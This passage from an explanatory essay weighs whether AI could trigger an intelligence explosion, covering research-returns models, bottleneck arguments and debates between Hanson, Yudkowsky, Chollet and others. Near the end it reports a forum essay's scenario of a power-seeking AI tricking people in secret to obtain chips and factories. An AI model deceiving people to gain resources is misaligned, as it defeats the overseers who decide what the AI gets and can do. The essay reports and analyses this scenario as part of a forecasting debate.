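where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The condition is usually stated in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady percentage if *r* equals 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. In Ord's equation, where the growth of *A* depends on A^p, this model has p = 1 + λ − β.

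Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days.

Economists can estimate *r* before anyone automates the research. When software quality grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software quality, so *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If software quality doubles 1.4 times each time research effort doubles, *r* is 1.4. The record of human research therefore gives some evidence about automated research, provided that the exponents stay the same when machines take over.

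Papers define *r* differently. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define it as λα/β, where α is the share of software progress that comes from thinking, as opposed to experimental compute. They set α at one half. The exponent on research labour in their model is therefore λα, instead of λ as in the equation above. They also measure a software improvement by how many extra parallel copies it is worth, whereas most estimates use training efficiency.

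### Ten times the pace in 17 months

To show how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. These values make *r* about 1.4 and λ − β equal to 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the doubling time for training efficiency in one recent estimate.

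| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, between the eighth and ninth doublings, progress becomes more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

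Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so progress over the whole 17 months averages only a little more than twice that pace. The model breaks down after about 19 months, when its equation goes to infinity. It reaches the tenfold pace less than two months before then, when it is a poor guide to what would happen.

The value of λ looks high as well. With λ at 1.40, a lab that doubled its research effort would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the reasons to expect less than a doubling. The timing depends heavily on λ, because *r* determines whether progress accelerates but λ − β determines how quickly. Davidson and Houlden's central value for the exponent on labour is 0.3. With that value, the same *r* and the same first doubling, progress would take about six years to reach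 the tenfold pace.

In one respect the example understates the speed of progress, because it assumes that research still moves at today's pace when full automation begins. If thousands of human researchers suddenly gained the help of millions of automated ones, progress would presumably jump at once.

### How large and how quick

Davidson and Houlden include that jump. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking at 30 times human speed. This gives it 900 times as much research labour. They then simulate what follows, with no growth in compute and no pauses for people to check the results. The simulation runs many times, each time with values drawn at random from these ranges:

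| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r*, by their definition, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The immediate speed-up is far below 900 because the number of experiments doesn't increase and researchers working in parallel duplicate work. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold and making them 30 times faster raises it another 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario guessed that AI progress as a whole would speed up 2- to 20-fold, with a typical answer of 5, which would mean about 10 for software alone. Davidson and Houlden chose a speed-up of 8, partly because weaker AI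 systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

The third row sets a ceiling on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated system takes 10^28 operations to train, while a person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching the brain would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, give or take a factor of 100. They guess that software could improve on the brain by a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10, because people learn from poor material and don't live long enough to do most of the learning their brains are capable of. In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the ceiling. They admit that these gains would be much larger than any on record.

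Davidson and Houlden estimate that an explosion driven by software alone would have about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 40 percent chance of fitting them into four months. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year at about 20 percent. A "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates from software and compute together. They assume that each contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements at the usual rate. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could rarely stay coherent for long, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one would require a major change in how AI works.

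They present this as a middle position, slower than the transitions of days or weeks that Bostrom thought plausible. Their rough comparison gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the central forecast of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

The feedback loop accounts for little of the central result. If every quantity takes its middle value, the pace starts at eight times today's, rises by about another sixth, and begins to fall after eight doublings, when *r* drops below 1. The model still produces about three years of progress in the first year, but almost all of it comes from the initial jump in research labour and would happen without any further acceleration. The feedback loop matters much more for the 20 percent chance of ten years of progress in one year, which requires both a high *r* and a distant ceiling.

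Eth and Davidson had already described a case like this. If software first doubled in three days and *r* was 0.9, the first year would bring roughly five years of progress at today's rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. This counts as a fizzle because each doubling takes longer than the last, but for the first few months it would be hard to tell from an explosion.

### Assumptions the authors concede

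Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers. They consider their estimate of the ceiling on software especially uncertain. They extend past trends without modelling how AI systems would make the improvements, so they can't say whether progress would come from better training data or from new algorithms. The explosion could be much larger than their range allows if a new kind of AI were developed, or much smaller if present methods stopped yielding gains soon after full automation.

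Two of Davidson and Houlden's simplifications affect their estimates in opposite directions. They leave out growth in compute, which would probably continue in practice and add to the progress. They also start the main simulation on the day of full automation, although AI systems that automate part of the research would have used up some of the easier gains before then. In another version, they made the speed-up build gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one hardly changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose from 17 to 32 percent. They attribute the rise to the higher *r* and more distant ceiling that they gave this version because it starts earlier. When they made each new system train from scratch, the results stayed almost the same.

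The meaning of *A* is a deeper problem. Chan and colleagues say it should cover both doing the same tasks with less compute and doing tasks that were impossible before, but they find it "frustratingly" unclear how to weigh the two. Existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers depends most directly on how much compute each one needs to run. Nobody knows whether *r* is the same for both. Eth and Davidson have a similar worry about their own formula, in which each doubling of all past research effort yields a fixed number of software doublings. They defend it with evidence from other technologies, such as the fall in the price of solar panels, but concede that an error here could turn their analysis "on its head".

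All three papers also make an assumption about how far thinking can replace experiments. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their equation for simplicity. Davidson and Houlden include it, but their formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. They call this assumption important. With α at one half, a lab with four times the research labour and a quarter of the experimental compute would progress just as fast. If a lab instead needs a minimum amount of compute to test each idea, most of the 900-fold increase in labour would go to waste.

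## The case that bottlenecks would keep progress gradual

Experimental compute is one of several things that extra thinking may be unable to replace. People who expect gradual progress argue that AI research, like most work, consists of many interdependent tasks, so the tasks AI does badly would limit how fast the research as a whole could go.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose a project takes ten weeks of a researcher's time, and AI learns to do nine-tenths of the work instantly. The researcher still needs a week for the remainder, so she can now finish ten projects in the time one used to take. However good the AI becomes at its nine-tenths, her research speeds up at most tenfold. Thorstad credits this argument to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to algorithms, which can't run faster than their slowest component. In general:

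speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI does and *s* is how many times faster the AI does it. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would go only twice as fast if AI does half the work, 10 times as fast if it does 90 percent, and 100 times as fast if it does 99 percent.

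Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a year's research into about five weeks, the pace in Chan and colleagues' example of an explosion. So the arithmetic supports gradual progress only if people keep well over a tenth of the work, or if their share shrinks slowly.

### Weak links in growth models

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put this idea into a model of economic growth in a paper first circulated in 2017. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes it as a model in which machines take over a growing share of tasks at a pace set outside the model. The three economists found that bottlenecks might restrain growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

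Models of this kind combine tasks with a formula such as:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, if σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). With ten tasks, each at a level of 10, output is 1. If nine of them rise to infinity, output rises only to 10.

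In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, notes that software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output, but not by an enormous amount. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19 percent.

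Jones and Tonetti tested the idea against the history of American industry. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore pays off mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines and people had still improved as they did, productivity would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little to output, because the other tasks hold it back.

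They then simulated the future, letting automation produce ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, income goes to infinity, but not until around 2060. Jones summed up the result as growth that could "explode — but slowly" in slides for a February 2026 talk.

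To make the historical estimate, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". The forecasts depend on how closely AI will resemble past automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because its author expects automation to come sooner. The model also covers the whole economy, including farms and building sites. AI research is mostly digital, so its weak links may be overcome earlier, and AI could improve very quickly while world output hardly changed.

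### Hanson's many parts and many firms

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the explosion in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap by one system. Yudkowsky expected one AI to become far more capable than anything around it within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", according to his own summary, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions.

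Hanson thought that improvement would be spread over too many parts, and too many firms, for one system to get far ahead of the rest. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), he reasoned that complex systems, such as organisms, economies and large programs, usually improve through many small changes to their details and seldom through one central redesign. He thought the brain was probably like this too, so he doubted that a few more innovations would be enough for human-level intelligence. If a program divides its running time equally among a hundred components, an engineer who doubles the speed of one of them saves half a percent. Even a major discovery about one component therefore gives its owner only a small lead, and a firm that depends on many such discoveries will need to buy or copy most of them from others.

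This is a better argument against one system pulling far ahead of the rest than against rapid progress overall, since thousands of small improvements made by millions of AI workers could still add up quickly. The history of AI since 2008 partly supports each side. One general method, training large networks on huge amounts of text, has worked for many different tasks, which counts against Hanson's view that ability comes from many separate details. But several companies have built such models, and none has left the others far behind. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of human brains, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

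### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than the one Chan and colleagues make. The claim he rejects is that machine intelligence will keep growing exponentially or faster until it is orders of magnitude above the human level.

He first argues that a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model had world population growing hyperbolically and reaching infinity by 2026. Population did rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good warning against extending a curve indefinitely, but it has less force against Davidson and Houlden, whose model includes a ceiling on software progress.

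Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, leaving even a cleverer angler with the harder ones. Even a small decline in the yield of research would become large over many rounds of self-improvement. The software argument already accounts for this decline through β, but Thorstad argues that its defenders need β to stay favourable for a very long time.

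Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for decades, and if the best algorithms are already nearly as good as possible, they can't get much faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. The weak-link arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that a bottleneck limits the gains, by an amount that depends on how much of the work it affects.

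The fourth bottleneck is physical constraints on chips. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are serious obstacles to better chips, but an explosion driven by software would use the chips that already exist.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on leading chips also rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Like Felten's chess data, this evidence depends on the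 scale used to measure performance, but it casts doubt on Chan and colleagues' assumption that gains in a model's ability enlarge the research workforce in proportion.

Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's use of Turing to support the proportionality thesis. Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that Chalmers equates intelligence with the ability to design machines, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

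### More AI researchers or more kinds of work

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an October paper from the research organisation GovAI, applies the economists' model of weak links to AI research. Karthik Tadepalli objects to the usual growth models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of AI progress that those models combine.

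Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Raising it is like hiring more AI researchers of the same kind. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, so raising it lets AI take over work that people had to do before. The model holds fixed the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to an imaginary lab with 1,000 human researchers. AI labour and research capacity are both measured in human researchers. The second-to-last column assumes that one task cannot replace another at all (σ = 0), and the last column uses his central estimate of σ = 0.61.

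| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research capacity if σ = 0 | Research capacity if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 90,000,000 | 10,000 | 350,000 |
| 99% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 900,000 | 100,000 | 870,000 |

With σ at 0, the lab never gets past the tenfold limit while people still do a tenth of the tasks. With σ at 0.61, a hundredfold gain in efficiency multiplies research capacity by 20, but another hundredfold gain less than doubles it because the human tasks have become the bottleneck. No amount of AI labour could raise the lab's capacity above about 370,000. If AI's capabilities grow until it can do 99 percent of the tasks, but it supplies the labour of only 9,000 researchers, the lab gains nothing because it spreads the same labour over more tasks.

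Software quality, *A*, follows the same kind of equation as in Chan and colleagues' model. A 1 percent rise in *A* raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. Tadepalli shows that two ratios decide what happens in the long run:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Progress keeps accelerating without more people or compute only if both ratios are above 1. Tadepalli calls this self-sustaining acceleration an intelligence explosion, and in his model the same condition makes *A* go to infinity in finite time. People always keep some tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to accelerate anyway. So an explosion doesn't strictly need full automation, even with weak links.

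To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. To estimate capability returns, he uses METR's time horizon and assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. He gets capability returns of 3.45, counting only the horizon growth that came from software.

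Both central estimates are above 1 but very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values at random from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the draws.

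These estimates count against the view that human tasks will be the main obstacle. They suggest that AI is taking over research tasks quickly enough to sustain the acceleration, and that a shortage of AI labour is more likely to stop it. But the capability figure depends heavily on the assumption that length alone makes a task harder for AI. Real models are more uneven. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. If some short tasks resist automation, perhaps because they need judgement that no test measures, the human share would shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates. His model also leaves out experimental compute, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. It also omits the possibility that AI could become much better than people at choosing what to research, which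 would make an explosion more likely.

### Whether automation could keep ahead of the bottlenecks

Those who think an explosion is possible reply that a bottleneck matters only until someone removes it. In a simple calculation, cutting the human share of research from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. In a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues, who cite the model, call this evidence indirect and acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

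The reply assumes that automation continues at a good pace as the remaining work gets harder. Companies will presumably automate the easy tasks first, so a steady fall in the share of work done by humans from 50 percent to 10 is weak evidence that it will continue to 1 percent and then to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti's history shows that automating new tasks can keep producing gains for decades, but the automation it describes also took decades.

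AI labour must grow as well, or the lab ends up in the situation described in the fourth row of the table. Every other limit must also give way at about the same time, because a lab that automates all its programmers may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

A permanent bottleneck wouldn't necessarily prevent an explosion. If people always had to do 1 percent of the work, research could still become up to a hundred times as fast before it stopped accelerating. Such a bottleneck would rule out the unlimited improvement Good envisioned, but it would still allow the shorter burst that Chan and colleagues have in mind. To rule out the burst too, gradualists need to show that a bottleneck would take up a large part of the research and last for years.

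### Gradual progress can be fast

Progress can be gradual, with no single large step, and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous from one millimetre to the next but still steep. In the earlier forecast it discusses, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Jones also expects gradual change, but over closer to 30 years.

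Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took up many of Hanson's arguments, gave the best-known definition of a slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he considered whether advanced AI would arrive through a breakthrough in one small group or through continuous acceleration across the world. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the economy before extremely powerful AI arrived, probably years before. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

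"Slow" therefore means different things to different writers. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff that went from the first four-year doubling to the first one-year doubling within a decade could be slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Christiano's test also measures world output, which may be a poor guide to progress in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but remains too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. Once it becomes large enough, output doubles within a year. That would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though AI never improved suddenly.

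## The case that knowledge and power depend on more than intelligence

World output depends on much more than how intelligent machines are, and some critics think what a mind can achieve also depends on much more than its intelligence. They argue that Good and later proponents of an intelligence explosion credit individual brains with abilities that people owe mostly to tools, institutions and knowledge from earlier generations. If they are right, a machine with a better brain than ours might gain far less from it than Good expected.

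### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, the philosophers Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish two things that the word "intelligence" often covers. They use "intelligence" only for an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", from the Greek for craft, for the more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. Human intelligence has hardly changed over historical time, but human techne has improved enormously. A ship's navigator today has much the same brain as one in the fifteenth century, but she can use a satellite receiver to find her position to within a few metres.

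The distinction matters for Good's argument because designing machines takes techne. A chip designer relies on software, measurements and manufacturing methods that thousands of other people developed. A machine slightly cleverer than that designer would need them too to design a better chip.

Jebari and Lundborg add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They conclude that if machines overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged, and that human organisations could keep AI under control. They reason that the more people vary in an ability, the longer a steadily improving machine would take to get from the level of the least able person to that of the most able.

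But the time a machine takes to cross the range of human skill also depends on how fast it improves. Human skill at Go varies very widely, and masters learn from a huge stock of recorded games. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and, after three days of practice against itself, played far better than the best people. A wide human range slows the transition only where machines can't learn this way.

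### Chollet's brain in an octopus

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, made a broader criticism in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He attributes the idea of an explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of both intelligence and self-improving systems. He argues that intelligence is always tied to a particular situation, including a body and a culture. A human newborn's brain in an octopus's body, he suggests, might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to hands, a mouth and a human upbringing. He adds that a gifted person 10,000 years ago probably grew up with a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read.

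Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He concludes that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, so improving the brain alone would help as little as speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. In his view, only a whole civilisation can create an AI superior to a human, and that AI couldn't build one superior to itself, just as no individual human can.

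Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and inferred that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains far more order than a random set of problems. He illustrated this with an eighteenth-century rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at:

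(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. A program with "73 percent heads" built in will do better on a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, but the rule does almost as well within a few hundred flips. The rule can also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, which the other program can't. Neither method works on every conceivable sequence, but the rule is more general in any world where coins have stable biases. By the same reasoning, people are more general than octopuses, and the theorem doesn't rule out machines more general than people.

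Chollet's evidence from high IQs is also weak, because human brains are so alike. No genius has had a brain a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky remarked that we can't infer anything about whether humans can reach the Moon from the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets. This objection removes a reason to think that better brains would achieve little, but it doesn't establish how much they would achieve.

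Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to about whether surroundings limit progress. Chollet accepted on the AI Podcast that self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky guessed that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold, and that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up only fiftyfold, because bottlenecks would remove 95 percent of the gain. Even so, a fiftyfold speed-up would fit a year of AI progress into about a week.

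Chollet's last argument is that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time without exploding. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020) similarly points to companies like Intel, where teams of people and computers already design better computers. The comparison shows that a feedback loop can run for decades at a moderate pace, but better AI would add to the workforce that designs it, which better chips never did.

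### An explosion made of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, all members of a Google research team, take the social view of intelligence further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They predict an explosion but call the picture of one machine bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the arrival of a new social unit of thought, whether fast or slow. They write that among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding their economic function, within an accounting system that they say was in effect more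 intelligent than he was.

Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three other researchers found the same pattern in current AI. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often resemble an argument among several people who question and correct one another. When the researchers deliberately strengthened this pattern, they found that it helped explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

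This is good evidence that disagreement and checking improve reasoning. It is weaker evidence against a single dominant system, since the whole argument takes place inside one model. Yudkowsky thought it mattered little whether a machine was described as one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursued its goals coherently. He also doubted that groups of people think together very well. In Kasparov versus the World, one chess champion beat thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. But chess gives a crowd little work to divide up, unlike designing and building an airliner, which no one person could do alone, however brilliant.

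Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with trillions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), in combinations they call "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. Evans and colleagues compare the outcome to the growth of a city. They don't estimate how quickly this would happen, so their forecast could be correct even if AI made years of progress in a few months. They write that the explosion "is already here", meaning that these new social forms have begun to appear.

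### Questions that thinking can settle

For the loop to work, greater intelligence has to produce knowledge. For some questions, a computer can check the answers without outside help. It can verify a formal proof, score a game or time a piece of code, so an AI system can make millions of attempts and learn from each result. A forum essay from the early 2010s, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, asked why no learning algorithm had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, did so a few years later and became better than any human player.

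Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be concentrated in work of this type, including software, games and mathematics. They report that leading models generally beat people on optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. They think a rapid acceleration might bring solutions to old puzzles in mathematics and new materials through computational chemistry, while progress stayed slow in messier fields.

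Other questions can only be answered by real-world experiments, which can be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a feedback loop. In the case of cars, a better car could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving it further. This process took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers had to limit how much they tried in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy. They doubt that societies would let AI developers expand such experiments quickly, and think societies shouldn't.

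Existing records can't always replace an experiment. Epic, a health-records company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in the old records was a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. A cleverer analyst might have noticed this mistake, but someone would still have had to try the tool in a hospital to find out how well it worked.

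Slow tests are weak links too. If a new drug takes four years to design and six to test, an AI that designed it instantly would still leave six years of testing. AI could greatly increase the number of new drugs by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials failed, and by having a hundred ready for testing at once. But each drug would take six years to test, and a hundred trials would need roughly a hundred times as many patients as one.

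Yudkowsky replies to such arguments that needing *some* experience doesn't mean needing a lot. An AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body, for example, but that delay would hardly matter. He also imagined an AI that could work out which protein would fold into a desired shape and then build its own biological machinery without relying on most of the human economy. The first point is sound, but the second assumes that the AI's predictions would be accurate enough to replace most laboratory work, which his critics doubt.

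Some errors may also remain no matter how intelligent a machine is. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast elections and other geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple tools, because chance plays too large a part in such events.

The need for physical experiments is a weak objection to an explosion in AI software, because AI research is mostly digital, but it is a much stronger objection to explosive progress in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That would require faster progress even in sciences that depend on slow physical experiments.

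### Capabilities that feed the loop and capabilities that change the world

Knowledge must also turn into power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. They consider power more important than intelligence for judging the effects of AI, and they think people gained their power through technology. New technology has often taken decades to have its full effect. Electricity didn't clearly raise productivity until almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors until they also rearranged whole factories around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more freedom to make decisions.

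Cunningham and colleagues build this gap into their model by dividing AI's capabilities into "narrow" ones, which help to improve AI algorithms, and "broad" ones, which help to produce economic output. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the loop, so they could accelerate without the broad ones.

Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well comes down to:

E + s > 1

*E* is the strength of the feedback within AI research, like the exponent *p* in Ord's equation. If it is above 1, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating. The second quantity, *s*, describes how the gain in broad capabilities from each 1 percent improvement in the algorithms changes as the algorithms get better. It is negative if those gains shrink, perhaps because useful data about the outside world is scarce.

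Suppose *E* is 1.3 and *s* is −0.5, which add up to 0.8. After ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency, algorithms would be improving at eight times their original percentage rate, and an AI company would see an explosion in its own benchmarks. But broad capabilities would be growing at only a quarter of their original percentage rate, so the company's customers would see AI progress slow down.

Nobody has measured *s* for broad capabilities in this sense, and it might not stay negative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples while it works, which would quickly help in other fields. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that neither excellent performance on one type of task nor an absurd mistake is enough to judge whether a system has broad ability.

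The economic evidence so far fits a large gap between the two kinds of capability. AI's abilities have improved enormously over the past three years, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in that time. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. However, most AI systems in the period surveyed were much weaker than the newest ones, and company figures leave out some of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study estimating that chatbots are worth substantially more to consumers than the companies earn from them.

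An AI trying to gain power would also have trouble getting started. The forum essay argued that an AI would need chips and factories to improve itself, but would have to obtain them with the limited intelligence it already had. In the essay's scenario, the AI depends on people who might become suspicious, and has to trick its way to resources in secret. AI companies now buy the chips openly with money from customers and investors, so this part of the loop already works without deception, though only as long as people want to pay for it.

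### A society of machines

Defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can use the critics' point in reply. If human ability comes from many people sharing tools and knowledge, millions of fast AI workers, such as the 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimate, could form a society of their own. They could write software for one another, keep records, specialise and run experiments on computers.

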